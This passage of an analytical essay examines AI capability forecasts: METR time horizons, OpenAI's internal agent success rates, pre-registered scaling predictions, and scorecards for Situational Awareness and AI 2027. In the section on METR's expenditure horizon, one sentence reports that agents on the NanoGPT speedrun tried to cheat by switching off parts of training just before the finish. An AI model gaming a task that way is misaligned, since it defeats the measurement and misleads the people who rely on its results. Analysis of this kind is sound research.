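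METR found that time horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software. For visual computer use, in which a model has to work from what is on the screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived images poorly. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If horizons for both software and visual computer use doubled every four months, visual computer use would trail by about two years. If they doubled every seven months, it would trail by three to four years. These estimates assume that both horizons grow at the same rate, which would need to be measured. For a physical task, making coffee in the real world, Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about two minutes.

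Even within software, a long 50% horizon does not mean that a manager can hand every shorter task to an agent. Kwa notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures are harmful or hard to spot. METR cannot measure horizons at that level. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, and a model with a 99% success rate would fail only three of them on average.

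Office work also has features that METR's tasks leave out. Lee observes that one task is often connected to others, that goals may change during the work, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. In a passage Witkin quotes, METR concedes that automatic scoring restricts the form of an answer and reduces the need for judgement.

Automatic tests can pass work that people would reject. According to *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026), human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because of poor quality or broken conventions. At that rate, if a model scored 81 per cent, maintainers would accept its solutions to about 40 per cent of the tasks. If the rejection rate stayed constant, the amount of accepted code would follow the same trend as the benchmark score, at half the level. If the rate rose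 as developers trained their models harder on tests, accepted code would fall further behind the benchmark each year.

Kinniment and colleagues tried to measure judgement directly in METR's November 2026 update. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored them. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticised AI benchmarks, was not surprised by the results. He welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work was needed.

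Two tasks are a small sample, and METR's staff may have particular tastes in evaluations. Like a benchmark score at the guessing level, a count of zero useful designs also doesn't show how close the models came. The result still agrees with Epoch AI's finding that the recent acceleration appears mainly in programming and mathematics. According to Infobae, METR's report on Anthropic relies on an index of easily checked tasks, which METR says may overstate the real improvement. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists their research rather than contributing fully autonomously, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

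METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which humans overtake AI agents in the improvement they achieve for the same money. The Decoder reports horizons between $0 and $3,300 for the six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, an open-ended research task. At METR's assumed rate of $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours of human labour, while people had put about $250,000 worth of work into the contest in total. The agents also tried to cheat several times, for instance by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

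Those models are no longer the strongest, and METR tested them working alone, whereas researchers normally work with agents. A sensible researcher with an agent ought to do better than either alone, but METR notes that in some of its earlier studies, people with AI help did worse than people without it.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

Companies have begun to publish how often agents succeed at their own staff's work. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Staff still rarely used agents for high-level planning. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding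 Agents* adds that on jobs of four to eight hours, a person had to step in more than half the time. An agent that finishes some tasks of several days may still fail on many that take an afternoon.

OpenAI estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The kind of work made as much difference as its length. Agents succeeded on 79 per cent of requests to monitor a training run, 35 per cent of requests to launch one, and 25 per cent of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure.

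Agents can save researchers time even if they fail more often than they succeed. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, an agent completes it 46 per cent of the time, and the researcher does it from scratch whenever the agent fails. If writing the request and checking the result take 15 minutes, the researcher's average time falls from 180 minutes to 112. If they take an hour, it falls only to 157. Kwa likewise notes that working out from time horizons how much agents speed up research requires knowing how long people spend on prompting, waiting and checking. OpenAI's researchers evidently think agents are worth that time. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports a survey of 101 of them in which the median respondent would give up 40 per cent of their team's staff for three months to keep their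 agents.

Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, used such data in November 2026 to argue that the famous forecasting graphs are badly misleading about real work. He estimates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and about 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are roughly six hours, 41 times Google's figure, and roughly nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's. Naam adds that the original AI 2027 scenario overestimated real task lengths more than a hundredfold, although its authors had said that benchmark times and real times might differ greatly.

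The nine-hour figure is partly an extrapolation. The highest 80% horizon on the METR graph that Naam reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. He estimates the horizons of newer models using a rule of thumb that every five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index doubles the horizon. OpenAI's 16 minutes is 15 times shorter than four hours, compared with 33 times shorter than nine. Newer models are surely better than Mythos Preview, so the larger figure may be right, but it depends on the rule holding beyond the models it was based on.

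### Whether the figures are comparable

Familiarity with the work could account for much of the gap. METR's times are those of newcomers, and the engineers who maintained its own code were 5 to 18 times faster. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) explains that OpenAI's length bands are based on estimates of human effort. If those estimates describe OpenAI's own researchers, who know the code well, adjusting for the difference between METR's two groups would reduce the 33-fold gap to between 1.8-fold and 6.6-fold. Naam allows for a difference of up to tenfold, which would leave a gap of about threefold. A company hiring an agent would still notice a gap of that size, because it would be comparing the agent with employees who know the work. Models' lack of the company knowledge that Aschenbrenner expected them to acquire is still part of the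 problem.

The two sources also define success differently. METR counts a run as a success if it passes the tests, while OpenAI asks whether the agent finished without human intervention. A run would therefore fail OpenAI's standard if a researcher made one small correction to otherwise complete work. Code may pass METR's tests even if a colleague would send it back. TechRadar notes that work at OpenAI can look finished but contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct, so OpenAI may also be counting some flawed work as successful.

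The 80% level makes the comparison particularly fragile. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible, whatever their length. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent must succeed on 94% of the possible ones, which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. On a curve where the odds are inversely proportional to task length, the 80% horizon falls by 75%, while the 50% horizon falls by only 30%. If more than a fifth of requests were impossible, no agent would have an 80% horizon. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for this reason, but the result depends heavily on the share of impossible requests he assumed.

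METR's 80% horizons are uncertain too. In the March analysis, using other reasonable curves as much as doubled them for recent models. That change alone would widen Naam's gap for OpenAI from 33-fold to as much as 66-fold, though a different curve might also raise the company's horizon.

Task selection affects the measured rate of growth. METR can give every model the same tasks, whereas OpenAI's staff choose what to ask for. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports the company's warning that staff may have changed their requests as agents improved. If half the requests are like monitoring a training run, with a success rate of 79 per cent, and half are like writing code for running models, with 25 per cent, the overall rate is 52 per cent. If the easier half then shrinks to 30 per cent of requests, the overall rate falls to 41 per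 cent, though the agents are as good as before. Progress would therefore look slower than it is if researchers trusted agents with harder work each month, and faster if they learned what agents are good at and asked for more of it.

Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's graph imply. He considers this slow growth more important than the gap itself, since even a hundredfold gap would take only about seven doublings to close, at one doubling every few months. The calculation below is a rough check of this using OpenAI's published success rates. It treats the two bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints, and draws a logistic curve of the kind METR uses through the two points.

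| Horizon on OpenAI's own tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Naam is right that the 80% horizon grew slowly, but the 50% horizon grew nearly as fast as METR's. The curve became shallower because the odds of success improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. This could happen if agents got better at long tasks while some fixed share of requests kept failing at every length. Four success rates are too few to establish this explanation, and both 80% horizons are far shorter than any task in either band.

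The forecast depends heavily on which of the two growth rates is used. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. Agents at OpenAI would close it in a year and a half at the benchmark's rate of 3.6 months per doubling, but would take eight years at 19 months per doubling. Google has published figures for only one period, so they can't help decide between the rates. OpenAI could settle much of the question by giving each new model the same sample of old requests and having the same people judge the results.

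## Predictions recorded before the result

If nobody specifies in advance whether a forecast will be judged at an 80 or a 50 per cent success rate, each side can pick the comparison that suits it.

Medicine and psychology have long had the same problem. If a company tests a useless drug on 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5 per cent chance of looking like a real effect, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. If the company publishes only that one, the drug will seem to work. Since 2005 the leading medical journals have generally refused to publish a trial unless its organisers publicly registered it and its main outcome before enrolling patients. Psychologists adopted the practice in the 2010s, after many well-known findings failed to replicate. Researchers may still run unplanned analyses, but they should label them as exploratory.

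Recording a prediction in enough detail beforehand stops an AI forecaster from choosing the curve, the data or the required success rate after seeing how models performed.

### How much a forecaster commits to

A dated prediction may still commit its author to little. *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4* grades predictions that a writer had published a few weeks earlier, in February 2023, drawing on scaling laws and earlier models. He could not grade some of them because OpenAI kept the model's size and training compute secret. For the release date he relied on the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave a 50 per cent chance of release by May. GPT-4 came out on 14 March, but that neither confirms nor refutes a 50 per cent forecast.

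A frozen formula is stricter, since anyone can put in a date or a model and get a number. But the formula alone doesn't define how large an error counts as failure. If it gives 60 minutes and the result is 94, its author can say the difference is well within measurement error, while a critic can say the forecast was off by more than 50%. To prevent this, a forecaster has to add a scoring rule that sets which models count, which version of the test is used, how error is measured and what score means the forecast failed. Even precise forecasts often lack such a rule. OpenAI's chief scientist named the loss at which he expects further transformative abilities, but he has not defined "transformative".

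Saks is right that Aschenbrenner's essay contains no registered test, but the broader charge that people who extrapolate scaling trends never register predictions is false. Pimpale and colleagues published their agent forecast eleven months before its target date. There are at least three other prominent cases, which differ considerably in how much they specified beforehand.

### GPT-4 before it finished training

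OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two predictions. One was of GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI made this prediction shortly after the training run began, using no partial results from the run. It fitted a power law with a floor to smaller models trained by the same methods, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. By Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute, that limit is no more than the compute used to train GPT-2. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the curve.

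The other prediction concerned HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems in Python. Here the smaller models used up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI registered its predictions before training ended, using only information from before it began. The formula was

−average(log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. Suppose a small model solves a problem in 5 per cent of attempts, so that −ln 0.05 is 3.0. If every tenfold increase in compute multiplies this number by 0.6, a thousandfold increase brings it down to 0.65, which is a pass rate of 52 per cent. The logarithm makes use of differences that an ordinary score hides. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts and one that succeeds once in 10,000 both look like failures on a test with one attempt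 per problem.

However, the method works only if every small model solves every problem at least once, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. The registered test therefore omitted problems on which small models show no measurable ability, the kind that matters most in the argument over emergence.

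OpenAI sorted the remaining problems into six groups by difficulty. It published a graph for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate, and wrote that its predictions for the other five were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 scored below the prediction. One possible reason is that the formula implies that enough compute would bring the pass rate to 100 per cent. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) adds a constant for error that no amount of compute removes. If that constant were 0.05, the pass rate could never exceed 95 per cent, and the difference would appear first on easy problems.

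The same paper applies the law to pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem in 10 per cent of single attempts has a pass@10 of 65 per cent. The choice of k changes how predictable the scores are, so a forecaster who chooses k after seeing the results has another way to improve the fit. A registration should therefore specify k as well as the formula.

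OpenAI's formula also does not predict the HumanEval score that most people quote for GPT-4, which is 67 per cent. That score is the ordinary average over all the problems, while the formula predicts the average logarithm of the pass rate over some of them. For two problems with pass rates of 90 and 10 per cent, the ordinary average is 50 per cent, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of 30 per cent.

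On another task, Hindsight Neglect, extrapolating from smaller models would have given the wrong prediction. The task asks whether a bet was wise given the odds, in cases where a bad bet won by luck or a good one lost. Larger models had done worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the decline. OpenAI had not registered a prediction for this task, which it cited as evidence that some capabilities remain hard to predict.

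The GPT-4 case is good evidence that a developer can forecast the results of a much larger training run from smaller runs of the same kind. It is a weaker example of registering predictions in advance, because outsiders learned of the predictions at the same time as the results. They can't tell whether OpenAI also registered predictions that failed. OpenAI said it planned to register predictions across various capabilities before future large runs, and hoped others would do the same.

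### Observational scaling laws

Outsiders cannot train a series of models from small to large, and most families of open models come in only three to five sizes. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) therefore pooled 77 open models from 21 families in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Families differ in how much ability they get from a given amount of compute, so they replaced compute with a measure of ability based on each model's scores on standard benchmarks.

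The study started with models' scores on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and HumanEval. It used principal component analysis, which finds weighted combinations of the scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first combination, roughly a general average, captured nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and the first three together captured about 97 per cent. The second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third emphasised programming. Within a model family, the first combination rose linearly with the logarithm of compute.

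An S-shaped curve then converts the three components into a score on some other task. To make the result easier to read, Ruan and colleagues also express a model's ability as the compute that a model of Meta's Llama 2 family would need to match it. For grade-school mathematics problems, with the model writing out its reasoning, the formula is

ln(Y / (1 − Y)) = 2.04 × log₁₀ C − 5.53

where Y is the share of problems solved and C is the equivalent compute in units of 10²¹ FLOP. The smallest Llama 2 model used 84 units, for which the formula gives 17 per cent. Ten times as much gives 61 per cent, and a hundred times as much gives 92.

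To test the method, the researchers fitted most of their curves to the 47 models that had used no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, and predicted the scores of the other 30. On several tasks that earlier work had called emergent, they could use models that scored only slightly above chance to forecast the rise in scores. Predictions based on compute alone were much less accurate.

A held-out test like this still leaves room for overfitting, because the researchers could see all 77 models while they designed it. They chose three components partly because three worked best in most of their experiments. For two arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter because many of the smaller models scored close to 100 per cent under the usual limit, which made the prediction trivial. Both choices are sensible, but the researchers made them after seeing the data. Ruan and colleagues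 registered their formulas to find out whether their choices had overfitted the method to the models they had.

They published the formulas in May 2024 and promised to report on new models after four months. By 1 September they had collected 20 new models from eight families. The largest, Llama 3.1 405B, used more than 400 times the compute of the largest model in the usual fit. Some of the paper's results do not come from this test.

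| Task | Formula registered in May 2024 | Models in the reported test |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words, questions in Persian, two kinds of arithmetic | Yes | 30 or more held out, then 20 new ones |
| Grade-school mathematics with different prompts | Yes | 30 held out, then new ones |
| AgentBench and AgentBoard | Yes | GPT-4 and Claude 2, held out |
| GPQA and MATH | No | Larger models held out from a later fit |

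On the four tasks in the first row, the predictions for the new models were accurate. On the mathematics problems they were reasonable, though slightly off when the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, and still more accurate than predictions based on compute. These results are stronger evidence than the original held-out test, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit models that did not yet exist. The researchers had named mean squared error as their main measure but had not said how large an error would count as failure, so "reasonable" is their own judgment. The comparison with compute is less subjective, because the predictions from compute could have turned out to be more accurate.

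There is less evidence on agents. AgentBench and AgentBoard each test models on a range of tasks that take many steps. Ruan and colleagues held out the top tenth of models (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark, GPT-4 alone on the other) and predicted their scores from weaker models. The predictions were close, and HumanEval had the largest weight in both formulas, so programming skill seems to matter most. But both models were already old when the researchers registered the formulas, and the September update reported no newer agents. In a further check that held out a fifth of the models on AgentBench, the predicted scores were somewhat too low.

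The method also needs a new model's scores on the standard benchmarks before it can predict anything else. In July 2024 the researchers clarified that their predictions start from those scores, not from training compute. Researchers can use a formula like this to predict that a model with certain benchmark scores will probably do well at a harder task, but not when such a model will arrive. Forecasting a date requires a second extrapolation, of the benchmark scores themselves.

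### METR's line of March 2025

METR predicted on 19 March 2025 that in under five years agents would independently complete a large fraction of software tasks that take people days or weeks. It based this prediction on its time-horizon trend, which had a doubling time of seven months. It also published the data and analysis code, so anyone could use the trend to calculate the expected time horizon of a later model.

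The table's rough projections start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025 and double every seven months. The last estimate comes from the newer task suite and the others from the original one.

| Model | Released | Line (minutes) | METR's estimate (minutes) | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 70 | 94 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 92 | 109 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 101 | 138 | 3 |
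| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 141 | 173 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 143 | 289 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 182 | about 720 | 14 |

CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* similarly puts the first four models one to three months ahead of METR's curve.

The dispute over METR's trend line began with o3, the first release to advance the frontier after METR published the line. Every earlier model had fallen close to the line, but o3 landed well above it. One critic took this as a sign of overfitting, since an overfitted trend line typically fits past results almost perfectly and misses new ones. The reply was that one result is weak evidence, because a developer may happen to release a strong model early, a model may suit METR's scaffold unusually well, and the estimates are noisy. METR (2026) puts its usual margin of error at about a factor of two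 in each direction, and o3 was above the line by a factor of only 1.35.

That margin slightly overstates the doubt, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon, including those of the models used to fit the trend line. In a later revision of their paper, Kwa and colleagues calculated that a point as far from the long-run trend as o3 would arise by chance about six times in a thousand. They took this as a hint that progress had sped up since 2024. The critic partly withdrew the objection after finding that o3 was close to the trend fitted without GPT-2 and GPT-3, which has a doubling time of around 130 days.

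The opposite mistake is to draw a new line through the latest two points. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 and a version of o3 in December. If METR had measured their time horizons then as 40 and 90 minutes, extending that pace would have predicted a horizon of over four and a half hours by early May 2025. No public model was close to that by then.

Later models gave stronger evidence than o3 could. All six in the table are ahead of the line, and the last two are far ahead. Lee notes that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, which was only two months older. Even with a doubling every 166 days, the fast end of the revised paper's interval, the line would have reached only 4.2 hours by the release of Opus 4.6, below the bottom of METR's wide interval for that model. The critic was right to distrust the line, but the problem was underfitting rather than overfitting.

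METR's forecast had no scoring rule, which matters because its wording and its trend line would be scored differently. Extended from 59 minutes, the trend line reaches 40 hours, a working week, in the spring of 2028. Models were reportedly finishing week-long tasks by November 2026, some 16 months sooner. That counts in favour of METR's wording, "in under five years", even though the trend line was much too slow.

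The measurement used to score a forecast can also change. METR's time horizon estimate for o3 is 94 minutes in one set of figures, 110 in the revised paper and 121 on the newer task suite. Depending on the estimate, o3 is three to five and a half months ahead of the forecast. The revised paper also includes o3 in the data for its fit, so testing the original forecast requires the March 2025 version.

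A forecast that is too low could do more harm as an upper bound than as a best guess. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it extended its trend six months ahead to put an upper bound on what OpenAI might reach, and compared that bound with the level a model would need to be dangerous. A doubling time of seven months allows growth of only 81 per cent in six months. If the bound is too low, an evaluator could call a model safe when it isn't.

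### What registration leaves unsolved

A forecaster can register a prediction about a benchmark and get it exactly right even if the benchmark is a poor measure of real work. Naam thinks METR's graph is badly misleading about real work, but he also says that its makers and other forecasters have in many cases been "stunningly accurate". A flaw in the tests can even help a prediction succeed. If a developer trains a model on public test questions, the model's scores may rise both on the benchmarks that Ruan and colleagues use as inputs to their formula and on the task the formula predicts. The prediction would then look accurate even though the model had gained little ability. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for such contamination.

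A formula recorded in advance keeps its original assumptions about what drives progress. Kwa and colleagues gave mid-2029 as their central estimate for a one-month horizon, with an 80 per cent interval about two years wide. They warned that the interval excluded most of their uncertainty, which came from possible future changes in the trend and doubts about whether it applies to real work. Infobae reports a related caution from METR's study of Anthropic that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, a formula fitted to those years would have started from an unrepresentative rate.

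A more recent forecast failed within months. A team measured the length of the tasks that models can do without writing out any reasoning, with data up to April 2026. Its median prediction was that this time horizon would exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and it expected 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The team tested GPT-6 Astra in September, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives an estimate of 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra scored 55 per cent on one set of abstract puzzles, up from 1 per cent for GPT-5.5.

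This case also shows how much choice remains in scoring a forecast after the result comes in. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so the usual curve no longer gave a sensible estimate. On the main set of 31, the curve gave a horizon of two and a half hours. The team then added ten imaginary benchmarks of very long tasks, assumed that Astra would fail them all, and got 19 minutes. Leaving out the saturated benchmarks instead gave 9 minutes. All three figures are above 7 minutes, so the forecast for 2028 was too low in any case, but whether Astra had already reached the 2030 figure depends on which method is used. A scoring rule written in April would have had to specify how to handle saturated benchmarks.

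Some forecasters say in advance what might end a trend. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable fraction of compute spending. Most forecasts don't name both a cause and a period, as this one does. But it gives no figure for "sizable" or for the slower pace, so its author and a critic could interpret the same data differently.

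Registration also does not make anyone report their failures. If ten groups each register a forecast with a one-in-five chance of coming true, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89 per cent, and readers may hear only of that one. Medical registries help because they also list trials that never reported results, but AI developers are not obliged to use any registry. Gaps in the data can have a similar effect even when nobody intends to mislead. METR tells readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, and at one point in 2026 the list had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

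A single publication can also contain several forecasts. The revised paper by Kwa and colleagues reports doubling times of 207 days since 2019, 143 days for models from 2024 and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, these rates give horizons of 3, 5 and 30 hours for February 2026. METR's interval for Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, includes the last two. Kwa and colleagues stated which rate was their main result and said they had little confidence in the recent trend, but a reader who remembers only a rate that matched the result will overrate the method.

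Finally, a short-term test supports only short-term forecasts. OpenAI's prediction covered one training run that used its existing methods, and Ruan and colleagues waited four months to check theirs. If one forecaster expects horizons to double every seven months and another expects them to double every four, their predictions will differ by a factor of 1.35 after four months. That is within METR's usual margin of error, so both could claim success. After ten years, their predictions will differ by a factor of more than 7,000.

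## How dated forecasts have turned out

Most AI forecasters never register a formula or a scoring rule, but many date their claims, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the claims with what happened. Accuracy has differed among forecasts of spending and compute, forecasts of test scores, and forecasts of useful work, so giving a whole essay a single grade can mislead.

### *Situational Awareness* after two years

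*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of Aschenbrenner's claims against evidence from mid-2026. It interprets ambiguous claims as a careful reader would have in 2024, and rates three claims as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade.

The input forecasts did best. Investment grew even faster than Aschenbrenner projected. For effective compute, the scorecard relies on a June 2025 audit by Nathan Delisle, who checked the essay's growth rates one at a time and found them roughly supported. But individual models lay up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend line, which is a year's growth in compute at Aschenbrenner's rate. After one year, that much scatter could hide a growth rate noticeably faster or slower than his.

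Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that most of Aschenbrenner's technology and infrastructure forecasts were right or on track as of May 2026. Aschenbrenner had said that electric power would limit construction in America more than chips would, and that natural gas would supply much of that power despite the cloud companies' climate pledges. Meta later ordered ten gas plants for one planned site. Dubach thinks several of these forecasts were months ahead of consensus, but that anyone who read the specialist chip press and investor presentations could have worked out most of them.

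The revenue forecast is usually counted as a miss. AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* (2025) quotes the prediction that AI would bring big technology companies over $100 billion a year by 2025 or 2026. The highest estimate in the scorecard, from March 2026, is about $60 billion. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew about 4.8-fold in 2025. At that rate, $60 billion would become $100 billion in four months, so revenue may have reached the forecast level by July 2026.

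Aschenbrenner made few forecasts of specific scores. The clearest was that models would master GPQA Diamond, on which the best model then scored about 60 per cent, within a generation or two. Dubach reports scores of 88.4 per cent for GPT-5 and 94.3 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

His claims about real abilities are harder to judge. He wrote that models would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. The scorecard rates this as on track, citing a score of about 83 per cent on GDPval, a benchmark of knowledge work, but this uses a test score to judge a claim about ability. AGI Friday, a newsletter whose writer read the essay in 2025, accepts the claim for homework and exams but finds it ambiguous beyond them, because agents still mostly failed at tasks on the open internet.

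The most disputed verdict is the one marked wrong, on Aschenbrenner's expectation that open models would fade as the leading American companies guarded their methods. The scorecard puts the best Chinese open models three to six months behind the frontier. A commenter replied that they were much further behind, and the scorecard's author conceded that the leaders could keep a lasting advantage even if open models didn't fade. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI 2027 team also measured a gap of about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but doubted the result because it implied that China already had a model as good as Claude Mythos Preview.

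Dubach found that Aschenbrenner's political forecasts had mostly failed so far. The government had not merged the laboratories into a national project, and it had loosened export controls that he expected it to tighten. However, some of these forecasts run to 2028, and the deadlines for his boldest claims have not passed either. Those deadlines are the end of 2027 for AI that can do an AI researcher's job, 2029 for the intelligence explosion, and the 2030s for decisive superintelligence.

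### AI 2027 against the calendar

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gave reviewers much more to check because it tells a month-by-month story with numbers. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the part set in 2025. Its report, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), expresses each result as a pace, where 1 means events are moving as fast as in the story.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
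|---|---|---|
| Largest training run, late 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP | Probably none much larger than GPT-4.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The best SWE-bench score was 72% when the team wrote its forecast. The team predicted a 13-point gain, but the score rose only 2.5 points, about 0.2 times the predicted pace. Growth in time horizons was much closer to the forecast. METR's 80% horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the team's timelines model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the mistaken curve the team had circulated.

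Because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, the team averaged the results by category and got an overall figure of about 0.65. The individual results have a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The story puts the start of its explosive phase in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At a pace of 0.84, that phase would start in May 2027, and at 0.58, the lowest category average, it would start in April 2028.

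*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, concluded in October 2025 that events were about a month behind the scenario. It credited Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82 per cent on SWE-bench, a score that depended on making many attempts and having another model pick the best. A commenter noted that, even accepting that score, models had gained 12 points in six months, while the scenario had predicted 15 in five, which makes actual progress a third slower. The scenario also predicted 65 per cent on OSWorld, a test of basic computer use, by August. An agent reached 70 per cent in early October, but on a revised version of the test that had lowered one older system's score by seven points and raised another's by eight.

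*AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026) follows 53 predictions. In April 2026 it listed 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, four as behind, 13 as "emerging" and nine as not yet testable. Its author says that most of the capability predictions are late, so some of them must be listed under a milder label than "behind". Security risks came earlier than predicted. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before a model does anything similar in the AI 2027 scenario.

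By August 2026 the team had raised its estimate of the pace to between 0.7 and 0.9, partly because the new grading left out the old benchmark forecasts, including the poor result on SWE-bench. The largest remaining error was in public concern about AI, which had not risen in the survey the team had chosen. In the story's mid-2026 chapter, the Chinese government also gathers its AI companies into one project, which had not happened.

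The team's weakest result in February was on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the research that improves it. The blog Second Thoughts reported that uplift was only 17 per cent of what the team had predicted. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17 per cent was a measure of pace, and that it was low mainly because they now thought uplift had been smaller at the start. If they had expected uplift to rise from 1.25 to 1.45, for example, and it actually rose from 1.08 to 1.28, the gain would match the prediction of 0.20. Measured from 1.25, however, the gain would be only 0.03, a pace of 0.15. Their reply is fair, but misjudging the starting point was still an error, and it made the whole forecast too early.

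Nine months later, this weak point became the main reason for thinking AI 2027 too slow. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a level that AI 2027 reaches five months later. Other measures still lag behind the scenario. A typical run of the AI 2027 model has an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Naam's estimate for the newest models in November was about nine hours, nearly four doublings short.

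### The moving dates

The AI 2027 authors never had a single forecast date. Lifland told AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's timing matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that this median had slipped to 2028 by publication, and that readers were better off treating the story as a fast case, at about the 80th percentile. The authors still considered 2027 the most likely single year. The most likely year can come before the median because a forecast event can arrive many more years late than early.

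Their median forecasts have since moved four times. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep even if it had to dismiss all its human programmers. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that could replace a team of the world's best human researchers.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
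| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project cited the new METR data and the strength of Claude Opus 4.6 as reasons for the April 2026 change. The November change was larger. Lifland's median for the same milestone moved from about 2030 to 2027 in under three months. The team also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

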